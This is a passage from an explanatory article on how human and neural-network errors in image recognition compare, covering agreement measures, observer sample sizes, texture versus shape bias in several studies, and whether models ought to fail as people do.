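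### Four observers and unequal accuracy

Each condition had only four participants. If people vary as much on distorted images as on clean ones, the mean logit of four people has a 95% margin of error of about 0.27, or about one unit of $\Delta$. The blurred images in the example could therefore have a true score between −5.4 and −3.4, which corresponds to human accuracy between 65% and 76%. An error of this size hardly affects the distinction between mild and extreme damage, but it could move conditions near a boundary into another regime.

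Four people also form only six pairs, and each person belongs to three of them, so the human baseline for a condition is quite uncertain. Because every model's score is divided by this baseline, an error in it shifts all the scores for that condition together. Such an error affects the ranking of models less than the claim about how far they are from the human ceiling.

Unequal accuracy is a more serious problem for the ranking. Xu and colleagues make the distortions equally difficult for people, but the models can still be much more or less accurate than people on the same images, which limits kappa. In the invented example below, accuracies are in percent, and the last two columns show the highest kappa each network could have with people.

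| Damage | People | CNN | Transformer | Highest kappa, CNN | Highest kappa, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 80 | 92 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Severe | 50 | 15 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If both networks shared as many errors with people as their accuracies allow, the CNN would look more human-like under mild damage and the transformer under severe damage. Xu and colleagues found the same reversal. A transformer can therefore have a low kappa with people because it is more accurate than they are, and a CNN because it is less accurate.

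Accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole result. Under severe damage, CNNs also had very low misclassification agreement with people for every distortion, and a gap in accuracy does not cap that measure. However, the measure is zero for a network that gives every image the same label, so the CNNs' low scores may reflect the collapse into a few categories that Geirhos and colleagues saw in 2018. Such a collapse is still a real difference between CNNs and people, because people's answers remained spread over the categories.

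A stronger test would use severities at which both networks match human accuracy, and more observers.

### Texture and shape

People and networks may make different errors because they rely on different cues. A cat has a characteristic outline, but a network can often recognise it from its fur alone. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a network that analysed small patches of a picture separately and added up the evidence, ignoring how the patches were arranged. It still recognised objects surprisingly well.

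Researchers use cue-conflict images, such as an airplane with the texture of elephant skin, to find out whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. According to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), shape bias is about 96% in adults and 90% in four-year-olds.

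*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on similar images made from 3D models. When the images showed only an object's outer contour and a conflicting texture, the networks identified the shape on 35% of trials and the texture on 27%, a shape bias of 56%. People identified the shape on 87% of trials when told to go by shape, and the texture on 56% when told to go by texture. The networks received no such instruction, so their results are not directly comparable with people's. But the networks' accuracy was well below 87% even when the researchers counted either cue as correct.

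Shape can be local, like the curve of an ear, or global, like the arrangement of ears, back and tail. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested the two separately. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local features, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered only the local contours, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had access to some local shape but not to the shape of the whole object.

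Researchers disagree about whether training can remove texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the bias comes from the design of CNNs and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. The 2025 study provides some evidence against this, since training on images adapted to imitate the development of human vision brought shape bias close to human levels on both a small and a large dataset. However, a high shape bias doesn't prove that a network uses global shape, which Kayyam thinks requires a new design, because the network might rely on local contours instead.

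A recent experiment tested global shape on far more models. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks, in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to the dpa-AFX report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the images included:

- black silhouettes with no internal detail
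- isolated textures, such as fur, with no outline
- pictures filled with many small objects, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the usual outline

No network fully reproduced the human pattern of accuracy across these conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette remained. Image-text models were generally more human-like than the others, but not when the test isolated or disrupted the overall shape. This limits the finding of Xu and colleagues that image-text models make the most human-like errors, because blur and noise usually leave some local detail along with the outline.

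In a follow-up experiment, Kato and colleagues filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could name them easily, but most of the models failed. Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026) reports that the models labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. These labels describe the crosses reasonably well, and all three are ImageNet classes. A test limited to 16 everyday categories would exclude them, so the same network might have chosen "cat" on that test.

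The silhouette results need not conflict with LAION-C, where the best models equalled or beat people, because the distortions remove different information. LAION-C's stickers and geometric shapes leave small pieces of the photograph, including the background, intact and visible in the gaps, and its luminance checkerboard largely preserves the detail inside each square. EVA-G's advantage over people was largest on these distortions. Mosaics, glitches and vertical lines disrupt local detail more thoroughly, and there people and the best models were roughly level. A silhouette removes all internal detail but keeps the outline, the cue that people use best. The studies also summarise different groups of models, since LAION-C's claim of parity concerns the best models and the *iScience* findings describe a large and varied collection.

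### Whether models should fail as people do

Xu and colleagues consider human-like errors a worthwhile goal for models. People lose accuracy gradually under most kinds of distortion, while models may do very well on one kind and fail badly on another. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that fails on the same images as people probably relies on the same stable features, and that users can more easily predict and accept its mistakes. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't measure whether users trusted such a model or could predict its errors.

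Li and colleagues consider human vision a standard that the best models have begun to surpass. They argue that models with higher scores on LAION-C now tend to be less human-like, because the best models combine many cues, probably including background pixels that people ignore. A Machine Learning for Science blog post (2022) about the 2021 study reports that none of the most successful models was especially similar to the brain, and that training on very large datasets worked much better than learning methods inspired by biology. The post compares building models to resemble the brain with building airplanes with feathers.

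The disagreement depends partly on whether the unfamiliar cues are reliable. A model that recognises a boat behind stickers from the surrounding water will do well on most photographs of boats but badly on a boat in a garage. Researchers could test this by replacing the backgrounds of the LAION-C images and measuring how much accuracy the best models lose. A large loss would mean that the models' lead over people depends on backgrounds that may change in use, while a small one would mean that the models rely on more robust cues.

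Whether a model should make the same errors as people depends on what it is for. A scientist who uses a network as a model of human vision needs it to make human errors, even if a network with different errors would be more accurate. For a system that checks a person's work, shared errors are a disadvantage. If a person and a model each label 80% of 1,000 images correctly, both will be wrong on about 40 images when their errors are unrelated, but on 120 when their kappa is 0.5.

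A driver who supervises a camera-based system can anticipate its failures more easily if it fails in the same conditions as a person would, such as thick fog, but the driver is also least able to take over in those conditions. If the system fails on a view the driver sees clearly, an attentive driver can correct it more easily but has less warning that a correction will be needed.
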